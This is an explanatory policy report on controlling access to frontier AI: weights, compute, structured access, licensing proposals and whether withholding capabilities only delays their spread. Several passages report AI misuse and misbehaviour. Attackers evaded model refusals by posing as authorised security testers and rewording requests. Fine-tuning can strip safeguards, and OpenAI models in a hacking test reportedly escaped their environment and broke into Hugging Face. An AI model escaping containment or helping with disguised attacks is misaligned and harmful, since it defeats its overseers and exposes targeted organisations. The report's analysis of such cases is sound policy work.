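# Restricting Access to Advanced AI: Licensing, Public Opposition and the Spread of Capabilities

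## What restricting access to AI means and how capabilities spread

Restricting access to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting only approved people or organisations use a model. A company can do this by vetting its customers. Governments can do it through licensing, which legally requires permission to develop, release or use a model, or through export controls, which require permission to supply a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Supporters of restriction fear that such models will help people break into computer networks or build biological weapons. Opponents object that restriction concentrates power in a few hands, and many doubt that it can work on something so easy to copy. The dispute became practical in June 2026, when the US Department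 of Commerce told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

### Weights and compute

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which hold what the model learned in training and determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that draws on advisers from more than 30 countries. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and this difference in cost causes most of the difficulty of restricting AI.

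Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computers can run it. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new examples, and this can remove the refusals its developer built in. A closed model therefore stays on its developer's servers. Customers send it requests through an app, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can monitor those requests and cut customers off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify it.

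Many people call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain why the term overstates what developers share. Most publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Some attach licences that forbid certain uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that these licences have much effect, and cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

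Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it and can pass it on. The developer also cannot make users install a fix. But users' independence from the developer also makes open weights useful, because an organisation can keep sensitive data on its own machines, and developers with little money can adapt a model to a language that larger companies neglect.

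*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so people can copy them without depriving anyone else of them. Compute, by contrast, comes from specialised chips, thousands of them in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Officials can count the chips, find the buildings and forbid a sale, and a handful of firms dominate the main steps of manufacture. Sastry and colleagues also note that controlling compute has limits, because some narrow models need little of it and could still be dangerous, and better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the amount needed for a given result.

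### Where a restriction can act

Governments and companies can restrict access to AI at the level of chips, training, weights, the hosted service or the individual user. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how American policy moved from chips to weights and then to a hosted service. From October 2022 the United States tightened controls on exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put weights under export control for the first time, covering closed models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The order of June 2026 applied to a hosted service, and legal commentators regarded it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model.

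Rules on training usually set a compute threshold, and a developer planning a run above it must report the run, ask permission or refrain. For users of the most capable systems, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes identity checks, activity logs and the power to revoke accounts. These controls work only as well as the provider knows its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in 2025 a state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to do most of the work of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations by presenting it as defensive security testing.

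*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades several dozen measures by whether the technology for them exists today. Tracking chip shipments, limiting open release and giving controlled access to selected users all received the top grade. Security for model weights received a middle grade, and chips that report their own location and models that resist fine-tuning received the lowest. The grades cover only engineering. A ban on open release, for example, needs no new technology, but it binds only developers the issuing government can reach.

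### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes a model as both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. A developer who publishes the weights gives people both, while one who keeps the weights and answers requests over the internet gives them only the tool.

Two kinds of control make this work. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building a copy, which would let them get around the use controls. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI put behind an API in 2020. OpenAI approved its customers, allowed some uses, forbade others (such as spam) and judged the rest case by case. It could block anyone who broke the rules.

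Shevlane argues that partial disclosure of a model cannot let through only the good uses, and gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users had a chatbot that produced nothing unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the whole system.

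One objection to structured access is that it puts power in the hands of AI companies. Shevlane replies that people who download a model can use it but have no say over how others do, so only outside rules, from governments or independent bodies, can share out the developer's power. He also doubts that wide availability favours the weak. Handcuffs are easy to buy, for example, but the power to arrest people remains with the police. His reply is a good answer to the claim that open release is the same as democratic control. It does not help much where no outside body sets the terms, and customers excluded by price or eligibility still lose access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists that exclusion among the drawbacks of controlled access, along with the exposure of users' requests to the provider.

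### What spreads, and what it would mean to stop it

Hosting also makes the number of people who use AI a poor guide to how many control it. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Using the chatbot doesn't give them its weights, and OpenAI can change the model overnight, refuse a request or close an account. The figure is a measure of adoption, which is how many people and organisations use AI and for what. Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to do something with AI to actors who lacked it. It can happen with hardly any adoption, for example if a single criminal group obtains a model that writes working attack code.

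Containment means keeping a capability within a chosen group of holders. Some advocates want this to be permanent, while others want a delay, often through a defender-first window, a period before general release when selected defenders can use the capability to repair their systems. Whether a policy succeeds depends on which of these it aimed for. A leak after twelve months defeats a policy of permanent denial but may be acceptable under one meant to give software companies a year to patch. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI for hacking, criticizes relying on restrictions but accepts that they gain time. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on who has to wait, which is a matter for theory.

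One measure of the delay is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. This lag can last forever even if every capability eventually spreads. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a race between a leading AI developer and a follower. The follower improves through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. In a simplified version where the follower does no research and the leader advances at a steady rate v, the gap G changes by v − δG a month and settles at v/δ, which puts the follower 1/δ months behind. If δ is a tenth, the follower never catches up and the best models remain in a few hands, but the follower acquires each capability ten months after the leader does.

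### Routes around a restriction

A withheld capability can reach others by several routes, and closing one of them may only send people to the next.

Someone else may independently develop a restricted capability. This gets easier over time as chips and algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of these improvements. More actors can afford a given level of performance, and every actor gets more performance for the same money. The largest investor reaches a capability first, and by the time smaller ones follow, it has usually reached more advanced capabilities.

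OpenAI encountered this route in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared would make fake news and online abuse cheaper to produce. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, in February, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, only in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI delayed the full release to study the risks and let the public adapt. They conceded that motivated actors could replicate the model whatever OpenAI decided, and students at Brown University published a similar one during the delay, partly to show that they could. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, although it admitted that state-level actors are hard to observe. This finding is equally consistent with the delay having helped and with the danger having been small from the start.

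Capabilities spread faster when a competitor releases an open model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks. OpenAI still controlled access to o1, but anyone with the hardware to run R1 could now get similar performance. Because released weights cross borders and cannot be recalled, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

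Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, doesn't require access to the original model's weights. An ordinary customer can ask the original model many questions and train a new one on the answers. Shevlane suggests quotas on requests as a defence, though a provider that sells answers can't set them very low.

Model weights can also escape through theft or a leak. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of theft, but they warned that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The better-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers and officials whom it approved case by case.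 A user of the forum 4chan soon posted a download link, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported, and Meta responded with takedown requests. That June, two US senators complained that Meta's vetting seemed minimal and that the full model had appeared online within days, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Meta had given approved users the file itself, so its approval process could not stop them from passing it on.

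Finally, people can get access through an intermediary. An approved customer may resell access, lend an account or build an application that passes along other people's requests, and the provider sees only the customer. A company that cannot buy restricted chips may rent time on someone else's.

These routes matter because they may give an actor a substitute, meaning another model or route that provides a capability comparable to the withheld one. A less capable model can be a substitute if it has the right tools. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a test in which a model found none of nine software bugs on its own but all nine when used with a purpose-built set of tools. Building those tools took months and expertise, so restricting the strongest models may still hold back the typical attacker, while doing little against the skilled attackers who worry governments most.

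### Opposition and opinion

Restrictions on AI usually come from governments or companies, but the public also exerts pressure. The term "public opposition" can refer to opinion or to action. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a US survey in which opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, which is a measure of opinion. In the stricter sense, public opposition means action to stop or limit AI, such as residents contesting a building permit, a union striking over the use of a model, or campaigners suing a developer or pressing for a ban. Unfavourable opinion may or may not lead to such action, and a person can dislike AI and still use it every day. The effect of opposition also depends on which layer of AI it targets. Blocking a data centre reduces the compute that a company can build in that place, but it doesn't remove model weights from other people's computers.

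The evidence, from theory to history, bears on whether AI capabilities already reach new holders faster than restrictions can take effect, and on what public opposition can and cannot stop.

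## Proposals to license developers, models and users

Software companies can usually release a product without prior approval and answer for any harm later, whereas licensing would require approval in advance. Since 2023, campaigners, companies and legislators have proposed requiring licenses to train, release or use AI models. Several plans that people call licensing would require something weaker, such as a safety test whose result the developer may ignore.

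### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, called for safety standards, a register that would let regulators see what developers were building, and some means of enforcement. Licensing was the strictest form of enforcement it discussed.

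Neither proposal led to a licence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations but not to get permission for them, and President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which brings extra duties but no licence requirement. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

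*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how a full system of prior approval could borrow from older agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug from the laboratory to the market and monitors it afterwards. Builders of nuclear reactors need a construction permit and a separate operating licence. Under a comparable system, an AI developer would need approval to train a model, to publish its weights and to offer it through an API.

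### Licences for developers, data centres and users

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit AI more capable than humans, proposes a licensing system in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Countries would turn their AI safety institutes, which study and test models, into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and would have to submit a risk management plan that included shutdown procedures. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Anyone developing an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application did not significantly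 raise the model's capabilities.

The compute licence covers much smaller operations than the training licence. A facility exactly at the threshold of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second would need 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, a little over three years, to complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It could not train a frontier model alone, so the licence is presumably meant to stop developers from splitting a run across many small sites or renting capacity anonymously. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, so about a hundred of them would reach the threshold. ControlAI doesn't specify a precision. At the 64-bit precision of much scientific computing, it would take around 2,900 chips. The choice of precision would decide whether a fairly ordinary university cluster needs a licence.

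Even below the thresholds, developers would be prohibited from building a system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, can escape its designated environment, or improves other AI systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models already write their own internal code, so a strict reading of the last prohibition would forbid current practice at the leading companies. A regulator could punish violations by withdrawing licences, deleting systems and pursuing criminal charges.

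For the United States, ControlAI proposes a commission funded by fees on the companies it regulates. Its members would serve staggered terms, with no more than a bare majority from either party. Anyone seeking an application licence would also declare the product's purpose and sector. Neither version describes a way to appeal, although people can ordinarily challenge an American agency's decisions in court.

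Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes controlling who can use AI systems by sorting the systems into three tiers: learning, exploration and frontier use. Anyone could use learning-tier systems anonymously. Researchers and businesses using exploration-tier systems would register and accept usage rules that tighten as capability rises, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these indicate different tiers, the highest applies to the whole system, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the learning tier by calling it educational. An AI agent that operates for long periods with authority to act on its own would move towards the frontier tier even if its other abilities were modest.

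Toh and Jain want independent evaluation bodies to assign the tiers, using evidence from developers. They also express the scheme as a formula, in which permitted access narrows as capability, autonomy and stakes rise, and widens with demonstrated safety. They give no values for these factors, so the formula can't yet assign a particular model to a tier. Like ControlAI, they describe no way to contest a decision.

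### The American proposals of 2026

The companies and legislators who wrote federal plans in 2026 mostly asked for less than licensing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June. The blueprint would require an evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

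Khan points out that such a rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. The blueprint relies instead on liability for severe harms and on publicity, since developers would disclose the findings and how they responded. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but would be weak against catastrophes, which a later lawsuit could not undo. The agency in the blueprint could only give advice, unlike the one Altman proposed in 2023, which could have taken away licences.

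Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, which he unveiled in July, has the same gap but puts a different agency in charge. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill sets no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs highly on tasks posing serious risks to security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so, and a new board would design the tests. A developer who withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a seven-day warning. But the developer would not need the NSA's approval or have to fix problems the NSA found, and could release the model after 21 days even if testing was unfinished. The bill has no process for disputes over test results.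 The firm's lawyers thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator in July. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. AI companies would at first share models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, quotes him as writing that "formalisation could quickly follow" once the tests had proved reliable. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, and praised the plan. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

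Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The Trump administration considered a similar plan that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In September, companies promised internal controls and outside audits under a voluntary accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed the FINRA-style body among proposed ideas.

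Anthropic began with the strongest position of the three companies. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an agency like the FAA that could block a model's release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic then circulated a much more cautious draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

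Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that covers developers who train models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under present law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made this complaint in more detail, in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin objected that the agency head would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. He also read the draft as stopping states from suspending a model on their own. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that the outside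 evaluators would need no government licence, and so would compete to offer AI companies the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Bullock was otherwise fairly positive about the draft. He called it more than other leading companies had offered and liked its provisions on auditors' access to information. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text left out some of what the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's promise to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. Cimino still defended the court procedure, so the promised rewrite would address the complaint about states more than the one about blocking.

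The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are changing the bill on the same point. It would originally have barred states from adding new duties in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. States already have their own laws, and Khan warns that if Congress overrode them before CAISI had working tests, neither set of rules would function for a time.

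### How the plans compare

| Proposal | Who must act, and when | Who decides | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licences | Developers above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; data centres above 10<sup>17</sup> a second; builders of applications | Independent national regulator | None described | Campaign proposal |
| Toh and Jain's tiers | Users of systems above the learning tier | Independent evaluation bodies | None described | Academic proposal |
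| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers of the most capable models, before release | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | Not needed, as CAISI cannot block | Company proposal |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | Developers of models with dangerous capabilities, 21 days before release | The developer, after the NSA gets access | No process for disputed results | Pending, with poor prospects this session |
| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Not needed while voluntary | Still an idea |
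| Anthropic's draft | Developers test and report; the government must act to stop a model | Federal court, at Commerce's request | A judge rules before any block | Rewrite promised in October |

Only the first two rows of the table describe licensing in the strict sense. The OpenAI and Warner proposals would require an inspection but provide no veto, and under Anthropic's draft the government would have to go to court.

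The plans are least complete on open-weight models. Toh and Jain have the clearest rule. Developers could publish the weights of learning systems and, under conditions, of some exploration systems, but never of frontier systems. ControlAI's training licence would apply before any weights existed, but its application licence depends on a regulator finding everyone who modifies a model, which is doubtful once people have downloaded it. Khan notices a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models, though a developer who has published the weights can't observe what happens to the copies. Warner's bill suits open models better in one respect, since the NSA would get access before release, when the developer still holds the only copy.

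Foreign models are harder to regulate. Warner's requirement applies when a developer introduces a model into interstate or foreign commerce, which would seem to cover a foreign company selling in the United States, but it is less clear what it could do about weights on a foreign website. Altman has proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage, according to Axios. Other governments would have a reason to join only while they lack comparable models. Toh and Jain concede that some developers abroad will publish regardless of the rules, and claim only that their tiers would make this rarer and more costly.

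### A hospital, a start-up and a foreign university

The two strict schemes would treat the same organisations quite differently. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records, a start-up wants to sell an agent that repairs software without supervision, and a university outside the United States wants to study frontier models on its own cluster of 200 H100 chips.

Under ControlAI's American plan, the hospital would need no licence if it bought a finished product, because the vendor would hold one. If its own staff built the tool on a licensed model, the hospital would apply for an application licence and declare its purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the tool closely resembled one already licensed, though any medical approvals would still apply. The start-up would need the same licence, but it could be denied automatic approval if its changes made the model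 significantly more capable. If the start-up rented a large amount of computing power, the cloud company would check its identity.

An American regulator could not license a cluster abroad, so the university would need a compute licence only if its own country had adopted the scheme. In that case 200 chips would put it over the threshold at 16-bit precision. It could query a licensed model without a licence, but ControlAI doesn't explain how a foreign institution would apply for a licence to build something with the model.

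Under Toh and Jain's tiers, the hospital's duties would depend on the model it chose. To use a mid-range model, it would have to register and have its use recorded. To use a frontier model, it would have to pass vetting, sign an agreement and work through a hosted service, because nobody outside the developer could hold the weights. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines would have to use a weaker model. The start-up might fall into the frontier tier because its agent acts alone, and would then need vetting that a large competitor could pass more easily.

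Toh and Jain would let a university download learning models freely and register for the exploration tier. They would give vetted researchers access to frontier systems, and they want an international standards body to publish common criteria. They don't settle whether a university approved by one country's institute would also be approved in another.

### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, responded to *Frontier AI Regulation* within days of its publication. He argued that if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, licences would give the few who hold them an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, and governments would have a strong reason to take control of the licensed companies. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave development open, so that the public could defend itself with the same tools.

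The objection has since gained support on the American right. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had backed Trump's lighter approach, wrote that the action "significantly escalates the centralisation of control", The National reported. In partial defence of Anthropic's draft, Bullock made the related argument that an emergency shutdown power is the easiest provision for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit it.

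Supporters of licensing can reply, much as Shevlane does for structured access, that a few companies already hold this power and only outside rules can attach conditions to it. ControlAI proposes a divided commission so that no single party controls licensing. Toh and Jain keep a broad middle tier for the same reason, though they admit that this only reduces the problem. The strength of the reply depends on the institution that makes the licensing decisions. Howard's argument is strongest against a scheme in which one official can decide alone and without publishing reasons. It is much weaker against Anthropic's draft, which requires a judge to agree, but that requirement also makes the draft slow in an emergency.

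Others fear that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to gain an anti-competitive "moat".

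Proposals usually address the burden on start-ups by setting a high threshold. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would exempt nearly every start-up, and OpenAI promises in its blueprint that the requirements would burden only the most capable systems. Khan objects that OpenAI never sets the threshold or specifies who pays for compliance, so a start-up would still face the full cost when it tried to join the leaders.

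Capture can also make rules too weak. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its tests with the companies it evaluates, and Khan argues that whoever writes the test for a danger decides in practice what counts as dangerous. Hassabis's body raises the same concern because the industry would fund it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on finance to argue that industry bodies can fill a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Khan proposes publishing the test methods, having them independently checked and giving the public agency final authorship. Khan adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves and avoid creating a market of private auditors. The 2026 record supports the fear of weak rules more than the fear of rules that shield incumbents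 from competition, since OpenAI proposed an evaluator without a veto and Anthropic's bill was weaker than the company's own June position.

### Free speech and legal authority

American law may limit licensing even if licensing is good policy. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil-liberties group, told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their First Amendment free-speech rights, including the rights to receive information and to speak anonymously. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a chatbot's output is expression like any other, and compares the alarm about it to earlier panics over new media. On this view, requiring a licence to publish a model is like requiring one to publish a newspaper, which courts almost never allow.

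Mark and Scher, who favour approval rules, think such rules could survive a free-speech challenge. They expect courts to protect text that people write with a model and training algorithms that researchers discuss among themselves, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. Even where speech is involved, courts have accepted licensing systems that have clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that require the government to justify a refusal. Rules aimed at particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, would face a stricter test, but Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. The Court has never ruled on whether software or AI output is speech, so their view is a forecast.

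By these standards Anthropic's draft looks safest, since a judge decides and the government has to prove its case. ControlAI's plan clearly specifies who needs a licence, but sets no deadline for decisions and is vague about the grounds for refusal. Toh and Jain would require most users above the learning tier to identify themselves, which conflicts directly with the anonymity that Coleman defends.

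The remaining objection is that no statute gives the executive branch power to license AI. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. In 2026 the government relied on export law and private pressure instead, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the administration's August framework as voluntary in name only. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of rule by the president less transparent and less stable than a statute, and they want Congress to create an expert agency with wider powers over technology companies. Defenders of improvised action can reply that it takes only days, and Mark and Scher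 themselves worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

Congress had passed none of these plans by late November, according to Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and existing state laws in California and New York require disclosure and reporting but not a licence. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and may try again in January. They will have at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, four more than that. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means the support of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

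## Theory: who is delayed when a capability is withheld

The licensing plans all assume that refusing someone access keeps a dangerous capability out of reach. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that this is no longer true. Foreign Policy published his essay in July 2026, after OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schneier calls all the usual controls futile, including limiting access to selected users, export controls, blocked queries, kill switches and a pause in research. He wants defenders to have the best AI instead.

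### The futility argument

Schneier gives three main reasons. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months, most rules apply to people in only one country, and most have no effect on a model that someone runs on their own computers. He adds that a small, cheap model can match a frontier model if it has a sophisticated harness, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and implements many of its controls.

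He is roughly right about the lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that these models were four to seven months behind. But the particular skill a company withholds may take longer to spread. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, the code that attacks them. Schneier cites Aisle, a Czech company that reproduced Mythos's findings with a smaller model and a better harness. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* explains that finding flaws and writing exploits are separate skills, and Aisle's result concerns only the first. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it, so cheap models with good harnesses may at present help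 defenders more. AISI also cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will match Mythos's jump in ability.

The lag also varies between users. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) shares most of Schneier's view but accepts that open models speed up expert hackers but can't simply carry out a whole campaign on request. A state with data centres may therefore wait only a few months for a withheld capability, while an amateur waits longer.

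Schneier is also right that most rules are national, but how much this matters depends on where the capable developers are. If only American companies have a capability, an American rule covers every holder until a foreign developer publishes comparable weights. Daniel Commey points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has. Chinese rules on public AI services likewise give Beijing no power over copies held abroad.

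Vinicius Santana Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, goes further and argues that restriction can make things worse. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools and to providers outside Western rules, where nobody audits what they do. Part of the evidence is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is weak support for a claim about governments and frontier models, because the survey concerns employees evading an employer's ban on products that anyone could open in a browser. It can't show what people do when no comparable product exists.

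Users can escape a hosted service's controls by running a model locally, but those controls can also fail on the hosted service itself. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. Over more than 1,000 sessions they flagged ten violations, and he got past those by rewording his requests. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing what the user intends. This is a reason to doubt refusals as a safeguard and to vet customers before giving them access. Uren believes that the same hacker could now manage with a model on his own machine, in which case vetting would only have delayed him.

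Schneier's reasons make a strong case against trying to contain a capability permanently, but a much weaker case against delaying its spread, because even a few months can help if someone uses the time.

### What defenders do with a few months

Schneier has come close to accepting this. In his June 2026 essay *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, he wrote that a ban could at best delay the problem briefly, and that the delay might be useful if people spent it working out what to do, though he saw no institution able to organise that. His argument for defence also supports a defender-first window more than he allows. He warns that newer models will attack software written by older ones, so defenders need the most capable models available. If so, getting those models before attackers do should help them.

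AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes an optimistic scenario in which a six-month lag becomes a standard period for repairs, but warns that much depends on who counts as a defender. Hugging Face, for example, could not get the closed models to help it analyse the July attack.

Anthropic tried to use the time through Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair it before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them, and some maintainers asked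 it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

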